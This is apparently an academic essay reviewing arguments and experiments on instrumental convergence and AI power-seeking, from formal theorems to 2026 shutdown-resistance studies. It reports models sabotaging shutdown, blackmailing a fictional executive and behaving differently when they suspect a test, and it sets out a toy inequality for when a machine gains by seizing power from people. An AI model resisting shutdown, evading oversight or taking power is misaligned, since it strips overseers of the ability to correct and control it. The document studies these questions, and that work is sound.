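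One commenter defended counting as a first approximation. If two containers of gas are joined by a sliding door, closing the door won't trap nearly all the gas on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles look like that. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and shut the door at the right moments to collect the gas on one side, but for an ordinary person with an ordinary door, counting arrangements gives the right answer. The commenter left open whether AI resembles this case. Turner replied that, even if most successful plans are dangerous, it is wrong to blame the set of plans and leave out how a system comes to choose among them.

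The gas example works because the particles' motion doesn't favour either container. Training is meant to favour some kinds of behaviour over others, so developers are more like the person with the device, though they have much less control over the result.

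## How much does the argument predict, and does it imply power over people?

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that collect a reward in every state they pass through. But many goals, such as a robot's goal of having a drink on the table by noon, depend only on the final outcome. Tarsney therefore gives the agent a utility, a number from 0 to 1, for each final outcome and nothing for the states on the way. He proves that in some situations, agents with unknown goals tend to choose power. He also proves that in other situations, nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing more about the goals. Neither result is about people, so concluding that machines would seek power over us requires extra premises.

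### Lotteries and random agents

Suppose a robot will end up putting coffee, tea or juice on the table, and we don't know which it is trying to bring. In Tarsney's model, the robot moves through a tree, where it chooses the path at some branches and the path is random at others. A plan specifies what the robot would do at every branch where it chooses, so each plan gives every outcome a probability, such as 50% coffee, 30% tea and 20% juice. Tarsney calls this a lottery. At each position in the tree, the robot has a menu of lotteries, one for each plan it could follow from there, and it picks the one with the highest expected utility. It can also toss a weighted coin to choose between plans, so the menu includes every mixture of any two lotteries on it.

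A "random agent" is one whose utilities we draw at random, under three conditions. Any set of utilities is just as likely as the same numbers shuffled among the outcomes. We can't rule out any range of utilities in advance. And there is no chance of the agent valuing every outcome equally, because then it would have no goal. If two options are equally good, the agent picks between them at random.

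A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing the utilities that meets the three conditions.

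### Four ways to rank power

Suppose the robot's left-hand door leads to a kitchen with only coffee, and its right-hand door to one with coffee and tea. The right-hand door gives the robot every option the left-hand door does, plus tea. If we ignore agents that like the two drinks equally, half of random agents prefer tea and go right. The other half can get coffee through either door and choose at random, so 75% go right in total. Tarsney proves that power in this sense, *inclusion*, is always strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent, because some agents have no use for the extra option.

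*Interiority* is a stricter condition, which requires the larger menu to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose the left-hand kitchen serves coffee 40% of the time, tea 30% and juice 30%, whatever the robot does. On the right, the robot can choose any drink and get it 60% of the time, with a 20% chance of each of the others. The robot does better on the right whichever drink it likes best, so every agent with a goal goes right, which makes interiority absolutely convergent.

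These two rankings support some of Bostrom's examples. A destroyed robot has only one lottery left, and a surviving robot could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing, so the lotteries available after survival normally include the one left after destruction. Free information never removes a lottery, because the robot can ignore what it learns and keep its old plan. Resources such as money fit interiority only if they help with every goal.

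Few real choices fit either ranking, though. Suppose the left-hand kitchen has only coffee and the right-hand one has tea and juice. Neither menu includes the other, but if we swap the labels "coffee" and "tea", the left menu fits inside the right one. Tarsney calls this *permuted inclusion*. It makes sense if power depends on how much an agent can bring about, whatever the outcomes are. Here, two-thirds of random agents go right, because only a third like coffee best.

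Permuted inclusion can also leave the odds even between two paths. In Tarsney's counterexample, one path gives the robot coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/3 and juice with probability 1/6, while the other lets it choose between two lotteries.

| | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path without a choice | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Path with a choice, option A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
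| Path with a choice, option B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping coffee and tea turns the lottery on the path without a choice into option A, so the other path, which also offers option B, has a larger menu. But a random robot is equally likely to take either path, because robots that prefer coffee take the path without a choice, robots that prefer tea take the other, and the two preferences are equally likely. Option B attracts only robots that would have taken its path anyway.

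*Permuted interiority* avoids this problem by requiring the relabelled menu to lie well inside the larger one. Suppose that going left gives 80% coffee, 10% tea and 10% juice. Going right lets the robot choose tea for certain, or a 70% chance of tea with a 30% chance of either coffee or juice. Suppose also that the best drink is worth 1, the worst 0 and the other 0.9. There are six ways to assign these values to the drinks, and going right is better under four of them. If the middle value is 0.5, each direction is better under three, and no middle value gives the left a majority. Random agents with values like those in the first case always have some probability, so going right is always more likely overall, although the margin can be tiny.

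### A choice that no ranking settles

The robot now faces two new doors. Behind the left door, it can rule out any one drink and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. Behind the right door, it can favour any one drink, which it gets with probability 3/5, while each of the other two has probability 1/5.

An easily pleased robot values two of the drinks at 1 each and the third at 0. If it rules out the bad drink, it is certain to get a good one, so its expected utility is 1. If it favours a good drink, its expected utility is 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A robot that is hard to please values one drink at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 if it rules out a drink it doesn't value and 3/5 if it favours the one it does.

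| | Rule out one drink | Favour one drink |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased robot | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard-to-please robot | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The three conditions don't determine which door gives the robot more power. We could meet all three and still draw the utilities so that nearly every random agent is easily pleased, or so that nearly every one is hard to please. Nearly all of them would go left in one case and right in the other. Tarsney concludes that no ranking can both compare every pair of positions and predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. This is true whenever there are three or more outcomes.

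You could still calculate a score for each door. To get one natural score, which Tarsney considers, you find the highest probability that the agent could give each set of outcomes (such as "coffee or tea") and average the results. The left door then scores about 0.69 and the right door 0.65. But a hard-to-please robot chooses the right door anyway, so you can't use the score to predict what a machine will do if it might be of either kind.

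More information about the utilities solves the problem. If the best drink is worth 1, the worst 0 and the other m, the left door is worth (1 + m)/2 and the right door (3 + m)/5, so the left is better when m is above 1/3. If we draw each utility independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely, the left door is better for two-thirds of random agents. But drawing utilities this way assumes something about how demanding the goals of machines are. A machine whose goal is met by almost any result needs protection against the few bad ones, while a machine whose goal is met only by one rare result needs a better chance of getting it. We can't compare these two kinds of power without knowing how demanding the machine's goal is.

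### Almost absolute power

The disagreement between the two robots disappears if one of them can have any drink it likes with certainty. Each then gets a utility of 1, and no position could be worth more. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty "absolute power", and no expected-utility maximiser would prefer anything else to it.

No real agent has absolute power, but nearly absolute power can still be attractive. Suppose a third door gives the robot a 98% chance of getting whichever drink it chooses and a 1% chance of getting each of the others. The hard-to-please robot's expected utility there is 0.98, compared with the 0.60 it could get by favouring one drink. The easily pleased robot gets 0.99, so it still does slightly better by ruling out the drink it dislikes. The third door beats ruling out a drink unless the middle drink is worth more than about 0.98. If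 we draw the utilities evenly, only about 2% of random agents value it that highly, so the shortfall matters less as power gets closer to absolute.

We can use the same figures to work out how much risk an agent might take. If failing to get through the third door means ending up with the worst drink, the hard-to-please robot should try if its risk of failure is below about 39%. The easily pleased robot, which can already get everything it wants, shouldn't accept any risk. Tarsney similarly expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximisers, except when they can already expect a very good result without it or when seeking it would mean giving up a lot. He adds that if future machines live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything close to absolute power, his results may be of fairly little use in predicting how they will behave.

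An agent might also be averse to seeking power, however useful that power would be. Tarsney accepts that no kind of power could then be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it. That seems right for an unknown machine, but it is less convincing for machines that people train, because developers who fear power-seeking will try to produce the aversion and have little reason to produce the attraction on purpose.

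### What random desires favour

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he gets a weaker result than Tarsney, largely because he lets the agent care about more things. His imaginary machine, Sia, can care about what it does as well as how things end up. Sia treats coffee from the left-hand kitchen and coffee from the right-hand kitchen as different results, and how much it wants one is independent of how much it wants the other.

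This makes little difference to the choice between a kitchen with coffee and a kitchen with coffee and tea. There are now three results to compare, and two of them are in the kitchen on the right, which has both drinks. If each result is equally likely to be the best, Sia goes right two times in three. But Gallow also proves that in any single choice between two actions, with nothing to decide afterwards, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This holds even if only one action would collect a great deal of energy, because Sia may want what energy can do but may equally want a world in which it never collected any.

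Gallow does find three biases. The first favours actions that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has three buttons. One has a certain result, and the other two each toss a coin between two further results. The value of a coin toss is the average of its two results' values, so it is less likely to be extremely good or bad. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the certain button is the best of the three about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%. Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources or inventing technology should generally leave less to chance. Self-improvement might leave more to chance, since Sia can't know in advance what it would choose afterwards.

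Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between *a* and *b* later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if each is equally likely to be the best, Sia keeps them two times in three.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first day's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best, so nine times in ten Sia will wait. Gallow uses another example to show that this bias differs from a desire to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia that commits to a whole plan at the start is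 much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more of the possible plans begin with playing.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list (survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources). He also doesn't think his three biases make human extinction likely. Removing people might remove a threat to Sia's future choices, but people also give it more choices to make. And a bias can make an action more likely while leaving it improbable. People who have to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

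The even odds depend on what Gallow means by random desires, and this limits what he can say about Bostrom's examples. The goal of a machine that calculates pi depends almost entirely on the number of decimals. Drawing Sia's desires at random would almost never produce such a goal, because each possible world gets its own unrelated value. Sia might rate a world with a million decimals as wonderful and one with a million and one as terrible. The goals that people worry about have a pattern that makes resources useful. Still, Gallow is right that we can't assume a machine's goals concern only results. People train language models to avoid certain methods as well as to complete tasks, and a model that has learned this may reject a more effective method.

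### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Bostrom's argument also requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would *promote* almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promote" means here. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this leaves open what that likelihood should be compared with.

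Sharadin concludes that when we say an action promotes a goal, we always have to name the alternative we are comparing it with. That alternative can't always be doing nothing. He imagines Artie, who has applied for a job that he will get only if he does nothing more about it. Doing nothing clearly promotes Artie's goal compared with phoning the department, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin considers two other baselines, which also fail.

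Sharadin then applies this to a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This gives him a reason to eat people, which sounds alarming, but you have nothing to fear from it unless people and poison are his only options.

Sharadin thinks Bostrom's claim is true if it compares having extreme resources with having none, but harmless because an agent will rarely have only those two options. If it compares extreme resources with moderate ones, the claim would be dangerous, but it is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is less likely to succeed with extreme wealth.

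"Just as likely" is probably a little too strong, since a customer with a million dollars could still buy the gum if the shop had doubled its prices. Bostrom's machine rechecks its 32 paperclips for similarly small improvements in its chance of success. But getting the million takes time and carries its own risks, so a machine with a modest goal would normally have little reason to try.

Goals with no natural limit, such as calculating as many decimals of pi as possible, are a harder case. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Like Gallow, he adds that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Suppose a machine can calculate 100 billion decimals with moderate resources and 1,000 billion with extreme ones, but none if it tries for extreme resources and fails. With a 5% chance of success, trying yields 50 billion decimals on average, so the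 machine should settle for moderate resources. With a 20% chance, trying yields 200 billion on average, so it should try. Sharadin's reply therefore works for a weak machine, but less well as the machine becomes more capable. People also have reasons to build machines with unlimited goals, for instance to make a firm as profitable as possible.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world look more like the goal. If you want to count all the sand on a beach, counting each grain promotes your goal. Buying a computer to help you count doesn't, because the computer isn't part of the finished count. On this account, acquiring extreme resources rarely promotes a goal. But walking to the beach doesn't promote your goal either, even though you can't count the sand without going there. Because the account leaves out such ordinary steps, it isn't much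 use for predicting which steps a machine will take. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with probability.

### Would a machine protect its goals?

Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. They distinguish choosing good means to your ends from having good reasons for the ends themselves. They say an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it can pursue the goal properly until it drops it, and afterwards it no longer has that goal to fail at.

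The coffee robot shows where this can be challenged. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of delivering coffee, and it can press a button that would change its goal to delivering tea. Pressing the button would reduce the chance of coffee to about zero, so a robot that rates its options by its present goal will not press it. The new goal would give the robot no reason to object to the change, but it has to choose while its goal is still to deliver coffee.

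Southan, Ward and Semler have a better case when a goal fades without anyone pressing a button. A woman who slowly loses interest in the violin isn't irrational, and she can lose it without ever choosing a bad means to playing well. If a machine's goals can fade like this, it may not do much to protect them. But that would be because, unlike the robots in the theorems, it doesn't rate everything it might do by a fixed goal.

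In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter called the whole thing a debate over words. The commenter fears machines that want something incompatible with human values, and want it the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, but doesn't mind if we use a word other than "goal" for that. This seems fair as far as prediction goes, since someone who cared about avoiding murder as Gandhi did would presumably refuse a treatment that made him willing to kill, whether or not instrumental rationality required him to refuse.

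### From useful to catastrophic

A machine might not seek power even if power would be useful to it, and a machine that seeks some power might not seek enough to threaten anyone. Thorstad separates three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the further claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently take away humanity's power, with catastrophic results.

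Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows that someone can find a resource useful and pursue some of it without doing whatever it takes to get more. Money is useful to him, and he hopes his employer will pay him every month, but his scruples stop him well short of robbery. Seeking total control over humanity would be a much bigger step, and hardly anyone takes it. Thorstad says this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

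His distinction exposes a gap in many arguments, but it is less reassuring about machines than about people. Most people find world domination unappealing because of human traits that a machine wouldn't necessarily share. People who worry about AI also may not need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which concerns a *wide range* of agents, because a single very capable machine could be enough to cause a disaster. Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

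### When everyone has power at once

One agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each of them could get any pizza with certainty, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power over the order at the same time.

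Suppose two of them want different toppings and neither will give way. If Ann can get anchovies whatever Bob does, Bob can't get a pizza without them, so they can't both have absolute power. To be sure of her anchovies, Ann has to make sure Bob can't stop her, whether or not she enjoys overruling him. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly rivalrous whenever agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

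He leaves open exactly when an agent benefits from disempowering others. It probably depends on how much the agents' goals overlap and how easily they can share. A machine that needs electricity competes with people if the supply is fixed, but not if it can pay for a new power station that leaves everyone with as much as before. If it wants an unlimited amount, it will eventually compete with people, however large the supply.

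### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith has given the best-known argument that machines would seek power over people. Thorstad sets it out as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can act on goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use.
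4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in ways that have a large effect.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. Losing it will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's future.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so you multiply their probabilities to get the probability of the catastrophe. For example, if you gave each claim 80%, the result would be about 26%.

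Carlsmith uses "misaligned" to describe unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Instrumental convergence supports the claim that a misaligned system will seek power, because power would probably help with whatever it is wrongly pursuing. It also supports the claim that alignment is hard, because power would help with most useful goals. But Carlsmith says only that a misaligned agent has an incentive to gain power "other things equal", and in practice they often aren't.

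Suppose a machine values complete success at 1 and complete failure at 0. If it cooperates with people, it expects v. If it tries to take power from them, it succeeds with probability s and otherwise fails completely. The machine also subtracts h for the harm that the attempt does to people. It tries to take power if

s − h > v.

| Situation | Cooperate | Take power | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
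| It would probably succeed and doesn't care about the harm | 0.60 | 0.90 | Take power |
| It would succeed only half the time | 0.60 | 0.50 | Cooperate |
| It subtracts 0.5 for the harm | 0.60 | 0.40 | Cooperate |
| People's goals hardly conflict with its own | 0.95 | 0.90 | Cooperate |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate three conditions that must all hold before a useful means turns into an attack on people. None of them requires the machine to feel anything. The machine must be capable enough to have a good chance of winning. There must be enough rivalry that cooperating would leave it well short of its goal. It must also give the harm little weight compared with that goal. If any of these conditions is missing, the machine does better to cooperate, even though more power would still be useful to it.

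A machine could also harm people without seeking to control them. Tarsney mentions that its final goal might itself be disastrous, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. It might also wipe people out or enslave them so that they could never threaten its power.

### How weak would its scruples be?

Thorstad focuses on how heavily a machine would weigh the harm of disempowering people. He accepts that machines will probably be misaligned to some degree, but not all misalignment is dangerous. A machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a machine would have to give far too little weight to disempowering people ("catastrophic underweighting") or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm ("rapid swamping"). A fixed penalty for disempowering people is not much protection if the machine's goal has no limit. For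 example, if a machine subtracts 1,000 for disempowering humanity but adds 1 for every billion decimals of pi it calculates, it will favor any plan to disempower humanity that gains more than 1,000 billion decimals.

In Stuart Russell's example of how such a goal might come about, people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad answers that a machine clever enough to do this would hardly need such crude instructions. He put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was far from the strongest available. Its answer was that it wouldn't infect anyone, because its aim would be to reduce suffering and save lives.

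The answer shows that a language model can recognise that an instruction has unstated limits, which an older program with a fixed score to maximise couldn't do. But it is weak evidence about scruples, because GPT-4o wasn't actually trying to cure cancer and gave up nothing by refusing. In terms of the inequality, its answer to Thorstad's question shows that the model can *describe* a large h. To find out how large h is when the model chooses, you would have to give it a goal, put people in the way and watch what it does.

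## Do trained AI systems seek power as a means?

GPT-4o was only asked to say what it would do about cancer. In other experiments, researchers have given language models a task, arranged for someone to stop them and recorded what they did. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism or blackmailed a fictional executive. The rates range from zero to well over 90%, and adding a few words can shift the same model's rate across most of that range. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of a real company. Such behaviour is instrumental power-seeking only if it serves a further goal, and other explanations fit much of it equally well.

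Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left systems that learn from experience for future work, so the theorems can't predict these rates. Two later papers extend the counting argument to such systems, and each extension requires an assumption about training.

### Systems that can be aimed at many targets

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption that an agent always chooses the best policy. They ask only whether changing the agent's settings can redirect its choice. Suppose a Pac-Man player can end the game at a ghost, an apple or a cherry. If the player maximises utility, you can redirect it by changing which of the three is worth most. Another player reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. It doesn't compare outcomes, but five of its six settings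 keep it alive. Their theorem doesn't cover a player that runs into the ghost whatever its settings.

The general result applies when every setting that sends the player to the ghost can be matched with n rearrangements of it that send the player to the fruit, and no two ghost settings share a match. Then at least n times as many settings favour the fruit as favour the ghost. This answers the question, left open by the earlier theorems, of whether more ways of matching guarantee a bigger majority.

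A training procedure fits this description too. Its setting is the reward function, and its output is a system that behaves in a certain way. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. The training method DQN explored so poorly that it never left the first room, so changing the rewards for the items couldn't get it to leave. A better method might explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. If that method trains a player that stays in the first room for the key, then swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will make it train a player that leaves the room for the sword.

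On this account, a system can be too weak to show the tendency to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli thought that the agents of 2022 were safe to train because they couldn't learn anything as complicated as staying switched on against their designers' wishes. They predicted that more advanced methods would train systems that seek power for most reward functions. This prediction goes well beyond their proof. It assumes that different reward functions would give the trained system different goals, an assumption they call speculation. It also gives equal weight to all the rearranged reward functions, as the earlier theorems did.

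The tendency to stay alive also requires settings that rank later outcomes rather than just actions. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the settings simply rank those five actions, the player will usually do something other than climb down, even when climbing down is the only way to survive.

Users redirect a language-model agent with each new request, and it can't carry out most requests while it is off. But its instructions can also include stopping when asked, so you can't work out how often it will resist shutdown by counting the tasks it might have.

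### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study how a trained agent will behave in a situation it didn't encounter in training. They start with all the reward functions under which its training behaviour was optimal. For the CoinRun agent, these include rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end in training.

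Suppose the coffee robot was trained in one building and is now in another, where it can shut itself down or go to any of nine rooms and stay there. Training did not fix the rewards for these ten new states, so swapping the rewards between states gives another goal that fits the training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the robot is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits.

In the model, shutting down gives its reward once, while staying in a room gives that room's reward at every step. At γ = 0.9, a room with a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 5 in total, so shutting down is better than staying there if its reward is 10. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 and staying in the room is worth 100. The same swap works for each of the nine rooms, so every goal that makes shutdown the best choice has nine counterparts that make staying on better. Leaving ties aside,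 the robot therefore avoids shutdown under at least nine-tenths of the goals that fit its training. With n such rooms, this minimum share is n/(n + 1).

Two modelling choices help produce this result. Krakovna and Kramar give the robot the reward for being off only once, whereas in the theorems of Turner and colleagues it keeps receiving that reward while it is off. They also assume that no reward is negative. If the robot lost 0.1 at every step, as it might if its designers wanted it to hurry, and lost nothing by being off, it would shut down at once. Their other assumptions are that the robot learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, that γ is high, and that the robot can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. They would like others to relax these assumptions and find out how often they hold.

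Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the assumption that every goal that fits an AI's training is equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could do many things with it, but she will probably walk away because she learned elsewhere that stealing is wrong. Trained networks generalise too, and Thorstad says a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

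Thorstad is right that networks don't pick at random among the goals that fit their training. But the CoinRun agent also generalised, and it had learned to move to the right rather than to collect the coin. To predict what a system will do in a new environment, you have to know which features of its training environment it learned to respond to. Thorstad accepts a more modest worry, that current training may give systems little experience of shutdown requests, and he thinks developers would do well to add some.

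### What reward does to a system

Turner had reservations about the theorems partly because a system's reward function is not the same as its goal. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) illustrates the difference with a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the steps that led to it, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it, more likely next time. Turner sees no reason why the robot would press the button itself if it later worked out what the button does, because the training strengthened its responses to rubbish. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care mainly about other things.

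In a note from 2023, Turner limits the argument to training methods that adjust a policy directly without modelling the environment. The essay leaves open what happens when the system starts out as a language model. This gap matters because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, scores and graders before anyone starts to reward it, so reward training could strengthen thoughts about the grader from the beginning.

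Turner's argument also rules out only one motive for gaining power. A robot that cares about rubbish has no reason to seize the button for reward, but it might want to control the button so that nobody can change what it cares about. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, makes this point and calls such behavior power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

### Four explanations of the same act

Suppose a model is working through a list of problems, receives a message that its machine is about to shut down, and interferes with the shutdown. It may be reasoning instrumentally, because it can't finish the list while it is off. It may be imitating human writing, which is full of people who fight for their lives and computers that resist being shut down. It may have misread its instructions to mean that its user wanted the list finished no matter what. Or it may suspect a test and treat the shutdown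 as a puzzle to solve.

Researchers can compare these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Arrange for the task to succeed without the model | Resistance stops |
| Imitation of human text | Remove the features of a familiar story | Resistance falls |
| Misread instructions | Say which instruction comes first | Resistance stops |
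| Awareness of being tested | Make the test look like ordinary work | Behaviour changes |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A model could learn instrumental reasoning from human text and then use it to pursue a badly worded request. The most useful experiment would copy the test with the backup robot. It would keep the order to finish the list but guarantee that another model will finish it. A model trying to obey an order to do the work itself would still have a reason to resist shutdown, but one whose only goal is to get the list done would not. None of the shutdown studies below ran exactly this experiment.

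A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with the wrong goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Training would then reward the good behaviour and strengthen the wrong goals that produced it, and the system would seek power more openly once it noticed that training was over. If that happened, low rates of power-seeking in obvious tests would be weak evidence of how the system would behave outside them.

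### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model had to solve maths problems and ask for the next one after each answer. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut down the machine. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

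The researchers then added instructions to allow shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's original post, gives several versions, from a polite request to an order that takes priority "over literally any other instruction". When the user's message told the models to comply, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. A clearer version lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and the strongest lowered it to 2%.

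Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, a rise from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model, than when it was in the user's message.

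A model can't finish its maths problems once it is shut down, so instrumental reasoning explains why models resisted shutdown. But a model whose only goal was to finish the problems would have had the same reason to resist after the user told it not to. The wording of the instructions had a large effect, which suggests that these models also try to do as they are told, and that their behaviour depends heavily on how they interpreted their instructions.

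Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake, that this is one study of one task, and that the problem was largely limited to one model once the instructions were clear. The last point is fair, but without clear instructions three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time, and users often forget to say what should happen if they change their minds.

### What happens when the order is clear

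Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment to find out why models resist shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the environment.

| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
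| Complying comes before every other instruction, and here is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including looking around first, so the 7% can't be compared directly with Palisade's figures. Some failures were misunderstandings in which the model treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions told it to keep requesting problems.

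The clear instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well, even in DeepMind's environment. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

The version that threatened to wipe and replace the model is the most informative, because a system that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it had more to lose, and Gemini didn't resist at all. This counts against a strong survival drive but doesn't rule out a weak one that a clear order can override. Researchers on both sides now largely agree that a drive to finish the task explains the behaviour better than a general wish to survive.

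Letting the model finish first also removed the resistance, as instrumental reasoning predicts. But this change removed the conflict between the two instructions too, so the result fits the misreading explanation equally well.

Suspicion that the shutdown was a test also played some part. In 33% of the episodes where Gemini didn't comply and had no advance warning, its written reasoning included a question about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures after a warning, but 89% of them included such a question. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may try to get round it without predicting that anyone will object.

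Readers of the post disagreed about how far the experiment supports instrumental convergence. One argued that the models recognise shutdown as an obstacle to their task, but that an explicit order currently outweighs this reasoning. He said developers can't write an order against every harmful step that might help with a task, and he expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning. Another replied that the experiment shows only a "narrow" kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model protects its current task, and is not evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

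Russell's coffee robot had only the narrow kind, since it stays on only to fetch the coffee. So the narrow reading doesn't refute instrumental convergence, but it makes the prediction depend heavily on the model's other preferences. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who would rather eat the food he finds on a walk but drops it when told. To know whether the dog is safe, you need to know his preferences for eating and for obeying, and how he behaves when the food is better.

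### Sixty-three thousand requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and a wider range of requests. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a request to stop and records what a model does next. The recordings come from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions in SWE-chat. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether the request comes from its operator. Seven models each face six requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

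The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model kept working on the task. The table shows Terminal-Bench in more detail. For the second column of results, the researchers ran 300 tests per model without the signature check. For the last column, they hid false requests to stop in data that the model had to read, so it was wrong for the model to stop.

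| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

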